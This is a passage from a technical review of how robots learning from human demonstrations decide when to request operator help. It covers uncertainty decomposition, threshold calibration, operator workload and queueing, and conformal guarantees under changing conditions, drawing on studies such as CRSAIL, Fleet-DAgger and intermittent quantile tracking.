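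High noise can also be a reason for caution instead of a request. Abouelazm and colleagues made the trained car brake to a stop when its noise estimate exceeded the 90th percentile of values from a validation set. In fairly dense traffic, this raised the success rate from about 74 to 76 percent, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

Whether a person can help also depends on timing. In the cliff example, the wind is just as strong for a person as for the agent, so taking over on the ledge might achieve little. But a person who took over before the ledge could choose the safer route. A score that rises only once the robot is in the noisy state may therefore trigger a request too late, even if the robot is right to ask for help.

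Whether an answer can teach the robot anything also depends on which situation the answer covers. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all the training data come from one region and carry no information about another. More data from the first region never reduce the uncertainty about the second, but a single label from the second removes it completely. Similarly, a robot that has only ever opened one drawer could practise on it thousands of times without learning which way a different drawer opens, but one answer at the new drawer would settle it. Asking may therefore still help even when more routine data haven't reduced the uncertainty.

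A team can budget for learning and safety separately. Questions for learning can wait until the end of an episode, and the robot can rank them by the expected fall in epistemic variance. Requests for safety need an immediate answer, and the robot should make them in states where human control prevents the most failures. To find these states, the team could take 200 episodes that reach a certain kind of noisy state and give a person control in a random half of them. If the robot fails in 20 of its 100 episodes and the person fails in 18, the robot has little reason to ask in that kind of state. If the person fails in only 5, asking is worthwhile unless handling 100 requests is a greater burden than 15 additional failures.

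### How well the split works in practice

Several studies have checked whether epistemic and aleatoric estimates measure different things. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports that a 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.88 between the two on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 91 percent for one of its models. If the two estimates rank inputs almost identically, a threshold on either will trigger requests for nearly the same inputs.

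A high correlation doesn't prove that the split has failed, though. *Not Just How Much, But Where* also reports the counterargument that well-calibrated models can produce a high correlation when the two kinds of uncertainty occur together in the data. For example, if every state has the same number of demonstrations, the σ/√n formula gives an epistemic variance of σ²/n, which is proportional to the noise variance. The correlation is then perfect even if both estimates are correct.

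A low correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates does not prove that the split has worked either, since two sets of random numbers would also be uncorrelated. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.048 in a study of object tracking. Its better evidence is that the aleatoric estimate was higher when the detections were poorer, and that the epistemic estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.24 between the smallest and largest models.

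Training each estimate on its own target can reduce the correlation between them. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a network on prediction errors and a separate part on ambiguity in the labels. This greatly reduced the correlation on five benchmarks without making the predictions worse. A robot version would probably need several people to demonstrate the same states, which would use up human time.

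The epistemic estimate looks more useful than the aleatoric one for deciding where a person should correct a model. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found that the epistemic estimate was strongly correlated with prediction errors on every dataset tested, while the aleatoric estimate was not. These models predict labelled concepts, not robot actions, so their errors don't include accidents caused by chance.

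The best test compares the uncertainty estimates with known correct values. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, 2026) created 13 datasets for which they could calculate the true uncertainty, and tested 17 methods. They define epistemic uncertainty as the deployed model's expected extra error, given everything that could still be true. For squared error, this is the variance of the plausible correct answers plus the squared distance between their average and the model's output.

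Suppose the plausible right actions have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01, but all five policies output 0.8. The epistemic uncertainty is 0.01 + 0.3² = 0.10, but the disagreement is zero. Wizgall and colleagues found that most methods tracked the variance of the plausible answers more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty, so they missed this kind of shared error. Removing noise from the disagreement score doesn't reveal the error, because the policies don't disagree.

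Disagreement can also depend on how the designer trained the networks. Young analyses a case in which networks fit their training data exactly and differ only because of their random starting weights. Doubling the scale of those weights quadruples the variance between the networks, even with the same data. In another case, the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same while training drives the disagreement to zero, and in Young's experiments the disagreement fell about a thousandfold. A threshold chosen for one training setup may therefore be wrong for another, even on the same task.

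### The bus-control study

In *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) studied a very noisy task in which agents decide how long each bus should wait at a stop to keep the buses evenly spaced. The simulated line has 22 stops, and passenger arrivals and traffic speeds vary randomly even in states that an agent has visited often.

In the original method, ten networks estimate the value of each waiting time. Training penalises disagreement between them and adds a bonus based on the size of their weights. The researchers originally intended this bonus to account for noise. A variant called "Epistemic-Only" keeps the disagreement penalties but drops the bonus, along with a small term that keeps actions close to recorded ones. "Aleatoric-Only" keeps the bonus and drops the penalties. The table gives rewards in thousands, and values closer to zero are better. The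 training figures come from three runs and the evaluation figures from two.

| Variant | End of training | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, ten networks | −435 ± 16 | −446 ± 2 |
| Aleatoric-Only | −519 ± 19 | −554 ± 34 |
| Epistemic-Only | −926 ± 170 | −863 ± 130 |

Epistemic-Only was the least stable variant, and one of its runs collapsed far below the others. On average, it did slightly worse than never holding a bus, which scored −841 in a single run. Its value estimates also became extremely negative.

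The variance between networks may have contained noise from the traffic, in which case penalising it would have made the agent far too pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues consider the result consistent with a poor match between the disagreement penalties and such a noisy task, but they caution that it doesn't prove that the variance measures noise. They also don't treat the variants' names as evidence that either variant isolates a single kind of uncertainty.

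Their later experiments support this caution. In a matched comparison, adding the weight-based bonus lowered the reward in all three runs, so the lack of a working noise correction does not convincingly explain the collapse of Epistemic-Only. In another comparison, agents trained on the average of the ten networks' estimates earned about 24,000 more reward than agents trained on the lowest estimate. The lowest estimate falls further below the average as the estimates spread out, whatever the cause. Using the average removed most of the bias in the value estimates without separating noise from ignorance.

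The study therefore gives a reason not to treat an ensemble's variance as purely epistemic, but it has little bearing on when an agent should ask for help, because it used disagreement as a penalty during training and none of its agents could request anything from a person.

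## Whether a target rate predicts the load on people

A quantile threshold fixes the share of past states that would have triggered a request. This target rate can be a poor guide to how often the robot will request help in future and how much of people's time each request will take, both of which a team needs to know to plan its staffing.

### Requested and realised rates

For the ring task, ThriftyDAgger had a target of 1 percent. Hoque and colleagues measured switches to human control at 1.15 percent of steps for novelty and 0.79 percent for risk, and considered both to be roughly within the budget. But the robot asks for help when either score crosses its threshold, and the same person has to answer both kinds of request. The share of states that trigger a request is

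P(novel or risky) = P(novel) + P(risky) − P(both)

If each of the two thresholds marks a share α of states, the total share marked ranges from α, when both scores mark the same states, to 2α, when they never mark the same state. If the scores are independent and the target is 1 percent, the total is 1.99 percent. The measured rates add up to at most 1.94 percent.

Halving the target for each of the two scores keeps the total within α, but the robot then asks for help too rarely if the scores overlap a lot. A more exact method converts each score to its rank among past values of that score, so a state scoring higher than 99.5 percent of them gets 0.995. The designer then takes the higher of each state's two ranks and sets one threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of these higher ranks. Apart from ties, a share α of past states lies above the threshold, however much the scores overlap.

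The rate can also fall below the target, because high scores tend to occur in runs. If a robot's score stays above the threshold for 20 steps of unaided driving, the record contains 20 states above the threshold. With an operator available, the robot would make only one request, and the person would control the steps that follow.

In the ring task, the number of requests reveals little about how much work people did. During 10,000 steps of training, the robot made 84 requests, or 0.84 percent of steps, yet people were in control for 4,153 steps, about 49 for each request. In tests of the trained robot with a person available, it made 27 requests in 2,122 steps. The request rate rose to 1.3 percent, but each request took only about 16 human actions, so the share of steps under human control fell from 42 percent to 20 percent.

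Firouzkouhi and colleagues ran ThriftyDAgger on three other simulated tasks, with trained models as the experts. With targets of 10, 25 and 40 percent, the experts supplied about 10, 28 and 65 percent as many actions as labelling every step would require. Each total is between roughly the target and twice the target, as the formula for two triggers allows. Long interventions could also explain the excess, since the totals include steps after the initial request. Even the 10 percent total is an average across different amounts of starting data, and the rate ranged from 6 to 13 percent depending on the amount.

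### CRSAIL's distance score

Firouzkouhi and colleagues developed their own method, CRSAIL (Conformalized Rejection Sampling for Active Imitation Learning), to avoid asking about states that resemble ones the expert has already labelled. It works as follows:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run this policy without the expert. For each state it visits, measure the distance to the fifth-nearest state that the expert has labelled.
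3. Choose a nominal request rate and set the threshold at the matching quantile of these distances, with the small-sample correction from conformal prediction.
4. Let the robot complete an episode alone, then ask the expert for the right action in every state whose distance was above the threshold.
5. Add the answers to the expert's data, retrain the policy and repeat from step 4 with the same threshold.

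In this small example, the robot asks the expert when the second-nearest labelled position, rather than the fifth-nearest, is more than 0.3 away. The expert has labelled positions 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. At 1.25, the robot has two labelled positions within 0.05, so it doesn't ask. At 2.0 and 2.1, the second-nearest labelled positions are 0.8 and 0.9 away, so it asks about both. In the next episode, the robot reaches 2.05. The two newly labelled positions are each 0.05 away, so it no longer needs to ask.

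Using the fifth-nearest state prevents a single unusual demonstration from making a region look familiar. On one task, the researchers compared the nearest, third-, fifth-, seventh- and ninth-nearest states and found little difference.

Because the questions come after the episode, nobody has to drop other work to answer them. But the robot gets no help during the episode, so the method suits training in places where failure does no harm.

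The three tasks were balancing a double pendulum, pushing a cylinder to a target with a robot arm, and hopping on one leg. Each method had 25 runs per task. The table shows expert actions as a share of the number needed to label every step. A run was successful if the robot reached 95 percent of the expert's average reward.

| | Pendulum | Pushing | Hopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRSAIL, nominal rate | 93% | 93% | 95% |
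| CRSAIL, realised rate | 3.4% | 28% | 37% |
| ThriftyDAgger, target rate | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| ThriftyDAgger, realised rate | 10% | 65% | 28% |
| EnsembleDAgger, realised rate | 10% | 54% | 86% |
| Successful runs, CRSAIL | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Successful runs, ThriftyDAgger | 22 | 17 | 22 |
| Successful runs, EnsembleDAgger | 22 | 25 | 25 |

CRSAIL needed about a third as many answers as ThriftyDAgger on the pendulum task and about half as many as EnsembleDAgger on the pushing task. On the hopping task, it needed a third more than ThriftyDAgger. The hopping expert usually falls after a few hops, so its data mix good and bad situations, and being close to a labelled state is a weaker sign that the current state is good. Firouzkouhi and colleagues consider this task close to a worst case for their method.

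A nominal rate of 93 percent means that the first policy would ask about 93 percent of the states it visits. On the pendulum, the realised rate was 27 times lower. The robot soon learned to balance for long stretches, and most states in those stretches were close to ones the expert had labelled. The researchers also varied the nominal rate on the pushing task:

| Nominal rate | 50% | 70% | 90% | 93% | 99% |
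|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realised rate | 8% | 15% | 23% | 28% | 61% |
| Successful runs, of 25 | 16 | 24 | 24 | 25 | 25 |

A higher nominal rate produced more requests, so a designer can use it to adjust the load but not to predict it. Raising the nominal rate from 50 to 90 percent added 15 percentage points to the realised rate, while raising it from 93 to 99 percent added 33.

### Fixed or rolling thresholds

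CRSAIL's requests fell during training because the threshold stayed fixed. Firouzkouhi and colleagues argue against recalculating it from the robot's latest states, since this would keep the request rate roughly constant however much the robot improved. They report that recalculating it periodically largely removed the decline in requests.

Abouelazm and colleagues take the opposite view in a study of a simulated car learning to cross junctions. They argue that the size of the uncertainty scores is unknown in advance and changes as the car learns. A fixed threshold may therefore be too high for the car to get advice early in training, or so low that the car comes to depend on the expert. Their car keeps a moving window of recent values for each of two kinds of uncertainty and requests advice when either current value exceeds a set percentile of its window.

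In an invented example, a robot's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a 10 percent target puts the threshold at 0.9. Later, all the scores either halve or double. The table gives the new request rate under three ways of updating the threshold.

| Threshold | Scores halve | Scores double |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the start | 0% | 55% |
| From a moving window, once it holds only new scores | 10% | 10% |
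| From all scores so far, half old and half new | 0% | 20% |

If the scores halved because the robot got better, the fixed threshold gives the right result, and the moving window produces needless requests. But if they halved only because training shrank the differences between the networks' outputs, a robot with a fixed threshold stops asking while it still makes the same mistakes. Doubled scores are also ambiguous. At a more difficult site, a 55 percent request rate may be a justified warning that the moving window would hide. If only the scale has changed, the extra requests would overload the operators needlessly. ThriftyDAgger's thresholds are closest to the last row, because they use the states the robot has visited throughout training.

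The two research groups also use different scores, which explains part of the disagreement. CRSAIL's score is the distance from a state to its fifth-nearest labelled neighbour. New expert answers can shorten that distance but never lengthen it, so retraining can't raise the score for a given state. The car's scores come from predicted rewards, and their scale changes as the networks learn. A fixed threshold is therefore easier to defend for CRSAIL than for the car. A team using ensemble variance could run some unaided test episodes after each retraining. If the scores have halved but the robot fails as often as before, the threshold should come down too.

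Abouelazm and colleagues expect the car to request help less often as its confidence increases. As with AIM, this reduction can last only while new scores are lower than the older scores they are compared with. Once the scores level off, requests return to the rate set by the percentile.

There are also intermediate options. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) presents a system whose criteria for detecting trouble adapt as the robots improve, which reduces requests. Firouzkouhi and colleagues suggest recalibrating to a target that changes over time, which would let a designer plan how fast requests decline.

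### The driving study's budget test

Abouelazm and colleagues also limit advice directly. In their best version, the expert drives for five steps after each request, and the car then can't make another request for five steps. This caps requests at one every ten steps, regardless of the scores. This limit is firmer than a percentile, but it also blocks a request if the car gets into trouble during the pause.

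The budget in the experiments is the share of training during which the car may ask for advice. So with a 50 percent budget and the five-step rule, the expert drives for at most a quarter of training. The table gives success rates after training, when the car drove without advice. Traffic density is the number of other vehicles as a share of the maximum, and the figures after ± are standard deviations.

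| Budget | Success at density 0.75 | Success at density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.55 ± 0.07 |
| 25% | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 0.61 ± 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.04 |

The researchers trained each version with only three random seeds, and the gains at 25 and 50 percent are small compared with the spread. The drop at 75 percent is more convincing because it appears at both densities and with a second measure of epistemic uncertainty. The researchers attribute the drop to the car relying too much on the expert. When they let the car end the expert's turn early, success with the 75 percent budget rose from 0.64 to 0.72 at the lower density, so the length of each turn seems to matter as well as the total.

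The test doesn't settle the dispute over thresholds, because every version with advice used a moving window. It also can't show how the requests would affect a person, because the adviser was a program that could answer instantly and never had two cars waiting.

### A queue for one operator

Suppose one operator serves several robots. They make 6 requests per hour in total, and each takes 5 minutes, including the time to switch attention. The operator is busy for half of each hour however the requests arrive, but the waiting time varies:

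- If the requests come exactly 10 minutes apart, no robot waits.
- If all six come at once, the robots wait 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 minutes, or 12.5 minutes on average.
- If they come at random, the average wait is 5 minutes.

The last figure comes from queueing theory. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) uses the standard formulas to plan a workforce of repair robots. For a single operator, they reduce to

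average wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here s is the average time per request and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that some take much longer than others.

| Requests per hour | Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 8 | 67% | 10 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 25 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes |
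| 12 | 100% | grows without limit |

A team that planned for 6 requests per hour but overlooked its robots' second trigger could get as many as 12. A robot that stops while it waits makes no further requests, so the queue can't grow without limit. With ten robots that each make 1.2 requests per hour of work, the operator is busy 79 percent of the time, and about two robots are stopped at any moment.

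The orbital paper recommends planning for workers to be busy at most 60 to 70 percent of the time, to leave room for bursts and breakdowns. At 65 percent, the operator in the example can answer 7.8 requests per hour. Ten robots that compute a score every second take 36,000 steps per hour, so the target would be 0.022 percent of steps. Because the two triggers might never overlap, each should get half of that, or about one step in 9,200. A robot would have to work for about two and a half hours to record one score that high.

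Sharing operators also shortens the wait. If two operators serve separate groups of robots and each receives 6 requests per hour, the average wait is 5 minutes. If they share one queue of 12 requests per hour, the average wait drops to 1.7 minutes, because no robot waits while either operator is free.

### Bursts with a common cause

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the load ten robots would place on one operator by multiplying the measured load from one robot by ten. Depending on the task, the operator would be busy between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of the time. If requests were independent, the average wait even at the highest load would be less than half the length of a typical intervention. According to the paper, however, these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long requests can wait.

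Robots that share a policy are likely to ask for help at the same time, since whatever confuses one can confuse them all. On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and driverless taxis froze and blocked traffic, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm the choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests spiked, creating a backlog, and some of the delayed answers added to the congestion.

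A threshold based on ordinary days would not have predicted this spike, and no realistic number of operators could handle every such event. The team also has to decide what a robot should do when nobody answers. A paused arm on a workbench may do no harm, but a stopped car blocks the road and may cause other cars to request help.

### LazyDAgger and the cost of switching

The time per request includes the time a person takes to switch attention, which is why Hoque and colleagues designed LazyDAgger to make interventions fewer and longer. It reduces switching by setting a stricter threshold for ending an intervention than for starting one. Suppose the gap between the robot's action and the person's is 0.006, 0.004, 0.006, 0.004 and 0.0004 over five steps. With a single threshold of 0.005, control passes to the person at the first and third steps and back to the robot at the second and fourth,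 making four switches. If control returns to the robot only when the gap falls below 0.0005, it passes to the person at the first step and back at the fifth, making two switches.

LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the person's actions, so that the robot sees how to recover from a wider range of states.

LazyDAgger made fewer switches than SafeDAgger on three simulated walking and running tasks. The last column shows how long a single switch must take, measured in robot actions, for LazyDAgger to use less human time overall.

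| Task | Reduction in switches | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 79% | 0 |
| Walker2D | 56% | 4.3 |
| Ant | 46% | 7.6 |

The researchers then had a real robot smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth, with a person available to help. In ten trials, LazyDAgger completed the task eight times and SafeDAgger twice. LazyDAgger needed 21 switches and 43 human actions, while SafeDAgger needed 53 switches and 34 actions. If each switch takes as long as 5 actions, the person spends the time of 148 actions with LazyDAgger and 299 with SafeDAgger. LazyDAgger takes less of the person's time if a switch takes longer than 0.28 of an action.

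The two thresholds were equal in the cloth experiments, so this result doesn't show the value of a gap between them. The better explanation is that LazyDAgger ended interventions by measuring the actual difference in actions. SafeDAgger relied on its classifier, which often returned control too early, and five of its trials ran out of time.

LazyDAgger has no setting for a budget, and the researchers acknowledge that tuning its thresholds by hand takes up extra supervisor time.

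A team can also reduce the delay itself. In *HELP* (2026), two people supervise twelve robots. One stays on the floor to watch the robots, reset them and flag those that need a takeover. The other does all the takeovers remotely, without having to walk between robots.

### Fleet-DAgger: ranking robots instead of setting a rate

A team with several robots can avoid predicting the request rate by letting the number of people on duty determine how many robots get help. In Fleet-DAgger, Hoque and colleagues update a ranking of the robots at every step and assign free supervisors to the robots that most need help. Once a supervisor starts helping a robot, they stay with it for a minimum time.

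Assigning people to the neediest robots caps the load, since ten people can never be helping more than ten robots. The number of robots in need that go without help becomes uncertain instead. With ten people and no minimum intervention time, the effective threshold is the score of the tenth-neediest robot, so it rises automatically when many robots need help at once. The charge λ in the cost rule similarly rises when human time is scarce.

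The researchers' preferred ranking puts robots that have fallen or got stuck first, then uncertain ones, then those at risk of failing. Early in training it ignores stuck robots, so that people can spend their time teaching. They judged each ranking by its return on human effort:

(people / robots) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

In simulations with 100 robots and trained models as the 10 supervisors, this ranking achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. Afterwards, the researchers tested the trained robots without takeovers, though supervisors still reset fallen ones. The table gives the number of successes.

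| Task | Random choice of robot | Ranked by disagreement | Preferred ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 746 | 618 | 771 |
| Four-legged walking | 207 | 257 | 257 |
| Turning a cube in a hand | 7,360 | 3,032 | 6,033 |

These results favour ranking less than the headline figure does. Allocating help at random worked almost as well as the preferred ranking on humanoid walking and better on the cube task. A ranking that put disagreement first and stuck robots second did worse than random allocation on two of the three tasks. The researchers matched the random method's human time to that of their preferred ranking, but did not match it for the disagreement ranking, so the amount of help may explain part of that difference.

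They also varied the number of supervisors from 1 to 50. On the two walking tasks, 10 supervisors gave the highest return on human effort, and going from 25 to 50 hardly increased successes. With only one, robots fell faster than the supervisor could reset them. In a physical test with four robot arms and two people, the preferred ranking again did best, but by a small margin over three trials.

Fleet-DAgger assumes that people can move between robots instantly. In the simulations, a supervisor stayed with a robot for at least 5 steps. If each switch took 5 steps, a person who helped for 5 steps and then left would spend 10 of 15 steps switching. A longer minimum would reduce the share of time spent switching, but raising it to 20 steps lowered the return in simulations without a switching delay. *Fleet Supervisor Allocation* (Akcin, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method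 for assigning supervisors that also copes with lost connections. It improved the return on human effort by up to 3.37 times in simulations with 100 robots.

Whichever method a team uses, the neediest robot should be the one for which waiting does the most harm. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies software agents that compete for one person's attention. If every question takes the same time and the agents have no other work to do while they wait, the person should answer the questions in order of how much harm each unit of delay does, starting with the most harmful. An agent may also find the answer itself while it waits, which frees the person for another question. A disagreement score doesn't measure the harm from delay or the chance that a robot will resolve the problem itself. An operator who follows the disagreement ranking would help a robot that is very unsure how to fold a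 towel before one that is slightly unsure how to set down a pan of hot oil, even though the first robot can safely wait for ten minutes.

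## Whether the guarantees hold when steps are linked and conditions change

The guarantees of conformal prediction and risk control hold only if new data are exchangeable with the calibration data, so that nobody could pick a new score out from the old ones more often than by guessing. Deployment can break exchangeability in several ways:

- Successive steps resemble each other, so one high score tends to follow another.
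- The robot retrains, and its new scores come from a different policy.
- The surroundings change. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, list changing environments, operators' behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as reasons why a calibrated threshold may misjudge the error rate.
- Each intervention alters the states that follow it.

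### Calibrating on whole episodes

Linked steps are the easiest of these problems to handle, because ranking one score per episode requires only that the episodes be exchangeable. Ward and colleagues calibrate their failure detector this way, and so does *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*.

*Episode-Calibrated Action Prefixes from Robot-Object Graph Forecasts* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice matters. A simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block and plans eight movements at a time. It forecasts where the block will go, then decides how many of the eight to carry out before looking again. In at least 90 percent of episodes, the forecast error should stay within 32 pixels from start to finish.

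The researchers calibrated this decision in two ways on the same 60 recorded episodes. When they cut the episodes into 877 short windows and ranked the windows separately, the rule allowed 6.9 movements on average, but the error exceeded the tolerance in 29 of 60 test episodes. When they ranked the 60 episodes by their worst errors, the rule allowed 4.0 movements, and the error exceeded the tolerance in 4 of 60 test episodes. Both calculations were correct, but the first threshold applied to a randomly chosen window and the second to an episode.

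### Why recordings without help predict only the first request

Suppose a robot completes 1,000 episodes alone and its disagreement score crosses the threshold at least once in 300 of them. With an operator on call, the robot would make at least one request in about 30 percent of episodes, because it acts as it did alone until its first request. The recordings also show when that first request would come. Limits on false alarms and missed failures per episode still hold because both depend only on whether the robot makes any request.

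The recordings can't show how many requests would follow the first intervention. For example, the score might cross the threshold while the ring is stuck at an angle, drop below it, then cross it again as the robot makes a second bad attempt. If a person had straightened the ring after the first crossing, that second attempt would never have happened. But the robot might then have reached the cylinder, which it never did alone, and needed help there. The number of second crossings in the recordings can therefore be higher or lower than the number of second requests in actual use.

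Li and colleagues also tested controllers that replanned as they ran, rather than only evaluating fixed recordings. One controller exceeded the tolerance in 15 of 60 simulated episodes. Recalibrating on separate episodes run with that controller cut this to 2, but the controller then called its policy for a new plan 55 times per 100 actions instead of 29. They conclude that every new rule for carrying out actions needs its own test in a running system.

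When a robot chooses among listed actions, calibration can account for the effect of human help. Yuan and colleagues calibrate on sequences in which the robot carries out the correct action at every step, whatever it would have chosen itself. Each observation then follows from correct actions, as it would if a person had answered the robot's earlier questions. After the first mistake in deployment, the observations may no longer resemble those in calibration, but the episode already counts as an error by then. The method requires someone to label every step of the calibration tasks. It is also harder to apply when a person steers the arm for 40 steps and leaves it somewhere slightly different each time.

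### Reweighting after the policy changes

Retraining changes which states the robot visits and what it does in them. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy, and adds a margin for how far the scores could shift by the next episode.

The designer can also reweight the old calibration scores. Suppose 80 of 100 calibration steps were slow movements and 20 were fast, and the retrained robot makes 20 percent slow movements and 80 percent fast ones. Each slow score should count for 20/80 = 0.25 and each fast score for 80/20 = 4. The designer adds an infinitely high score with the new step's weight, then takes the quantile of the weighted scores. The 20 fast scores carry 80 percent of the calibration set's weight, so the set is about as informative as 31 equally weighted scores.

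Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested the effect of a policy change using 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm and a fixed model that predicted what the camera would see next. They simulated the change by drawing small movements more often for calibration and large ones more often for testing. Under the strongest shift, prediction sets meant to contain the true outcome 90 percent of the time contained it only 55 percent of the time. Reweighting restored this to about 91 percent, but reduced the effective size of the calibration set from 500 to 73.

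The repair assumes that the same action in the same state still has the same range of outcomes, which would not be true if the gripper had worn. It also requires the ratio between the new and old frequencies. Mittal and Gupta created their shift along a single known feature, the size of the movement. In a longer deployment, the ratio has to account for how often each policy reaches each state as well as what it does there. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), these methods have been held back in practice because such quantities are hard to estimate, particularly for high-dimensional data. Reweighting also cannot help if the new policy reaches states that the old one never visited.

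The robot's own behavior can also cause the shift. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) uses the term "feedback covariate shift" for cases where a policy learned from past data affects which data come next. A robot that retrains on human interventions is one such case. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) notes that pedestrians adjust to a robot's plan, which breaks guarantees calibrated on simulations containing only people. Its method simulates their reaction to each new plan and recalculates the safety margin.

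### An average limit can hide a bad group

Even when every assumption holds, a conformal guarantee holds only on average across situations. In an invented example, a warehouse uses one threshold around the clock, with a 10 percent limit on missed failures.

| | Failures | Missed failures | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day shift | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Night shift | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| Both | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

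The warehouse meets its limit, but at night the robot gives no warning of more than half its failures.

The designer can fix this by calibrating each shift separately. Each shift needs at least 9 recorded failures for a 10 percent limit, and the night threshold would have to be lower, which means more false alarms at night. But the limit then holds for each shift, however the work is divided between them.

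This works for a few groups that the designer defines in advance. A hundred combinations of object and lighting would need at least 900 failures. Guaranteeing every individual situation is generally impossible without assumptions about the data. Li and colleagues caution that their 90 percent guarantee doesn't apply separately to the rare episodes in which something badly blocks the view.

### Moving the threshold after each error

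Online methods give up exchangeability altogether and correct the threshold as errors come in. In quantile tracking, the robot draws an interval around its planned action, reaching a distance q to either side. It then sees what the expert would have done. If the expert's action lies outside the interval, err is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The update is

new q = q + γ × (err − α)

Here α is the target error rate and γ sets the size of the correction. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.01, each error widens the reach by 0.009 and each success narrows it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one step in ten is an error.

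The proof of the long-run error rate is short. Over T steps, q changes in total by γ times the difference between the number of errors and αT. It can't drift far, because once q exceeds the largest possible error, B, errors stop and q falls, while below zero every step is an error and q rises. The total change is therefore at most B + γ, and the error rate differs from α by at most

(B + γ) / (γT)

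The guarantee holds however the steps are related, even if the robot's actions affect what it sees next. But it limits errors only on average over time, so they may be concentrated just after conditions change, when they are most likely to do harm.

### Intermittent quantile tracking

Quantile tracking needs the expert's action at every step, which is the expense that a request threshold is meant to avoid. Zhao and colleagues adapted it to occasional labels in intermittent quantile tracking. When the robot doesn't see the expert's action, q stays the same. When it does, the update is

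new q = q + (γ/p) × (err − α)

where p is the chance that the robot would see the expert's action at that step. If the person steps in unasked with probability h and the robot asks with probability r, then p = h + r − hr.

Suppose q is 0.010, γ is 0.002 and α is 0.1. The robot isn't asking, and the person has a 20 percent chance of stepping in anyway. The person does step in, and the correct action lies outside the interval:

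0.010 + (0.002/0.2) × 0.9 = 0.019

If the action had been inside, q would have fallen to 0.009. If the robot had asked, p would have been 1 and the error would have raised q only to 0.0118. The division gives an unrequested label five times the weight because the robot receives only about one in five of them. Without the division, the steps at which the robot asked would dominate the estimate.

For a constant γ and p, the bound on the gap between the error rate and α becomes

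B/(γT) + 1/(pT)

If B is 0.1, the bound is 0.55 percentage points over 10,000 steps but 55 points over 100 steps, which offers no protection. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the interval fluctuate more.

Zhao and colleagues state the bound for the error rate itself, which is too strong. In a particular deployment, the robot may by chance see few of its errors, and the interval then stays too narrow. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) restates the result in terms of expected coverage, averaged over which labels happen to arrive.

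The method also assumes that, given what the robot can see, the person's decision to step in doesn't depend on whether the robot is wrong, but real supervisors step in because it is wrong. Suppose they step in at 40 percent of the steps where the robot errs and 10 percent of the others, while the method assumes 20 percent throughout. The rises and falls in q then balance at an error rate of 2.7 percent instead of 10, so the intervals are wider than necessary and trigger more requests.

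### How far coverage fell short on stock prices

Zhao and colleagues first tested the update on forecasts of Amazon's share price. The target coverage was 90 percent, and the true price was visible only 10 percent of the time. They scaled the step size to the largest recent error and ran the update with and without dividing by p. Because p was fixed at 0.1, dividing by it only makes the step ten times larger, so the table combines both versions and gives the step size after any division.

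| Step size, as a multiple of the largest recent error | Coverage, autoregressive model | Average interval width, autoregressive model | Coverage, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | 9 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 17 | 81% |
| 1 | 90% | 47 | 90% |
| 10 | 94% | 425 | 92% |

The autoregressive model forecasts from the last three prices, and the transformer is a neural network that the researchers retrained only every 100 steps. At the smallest step size, coverage was 69 percent for the autoregressive model and 36 percent for the transformer, and the transformer's longest unbroken run of errors averaged 213 steps. The interval was widening too slowly to catch up. At the largest step size, coverage exceeded the target, but the intervals were about nine times as wide as at the next-largest. The long-run bound applies to every row, so a designer can't use it to choose among them for a deployment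 of ordinary length.

### ConformalDAgger

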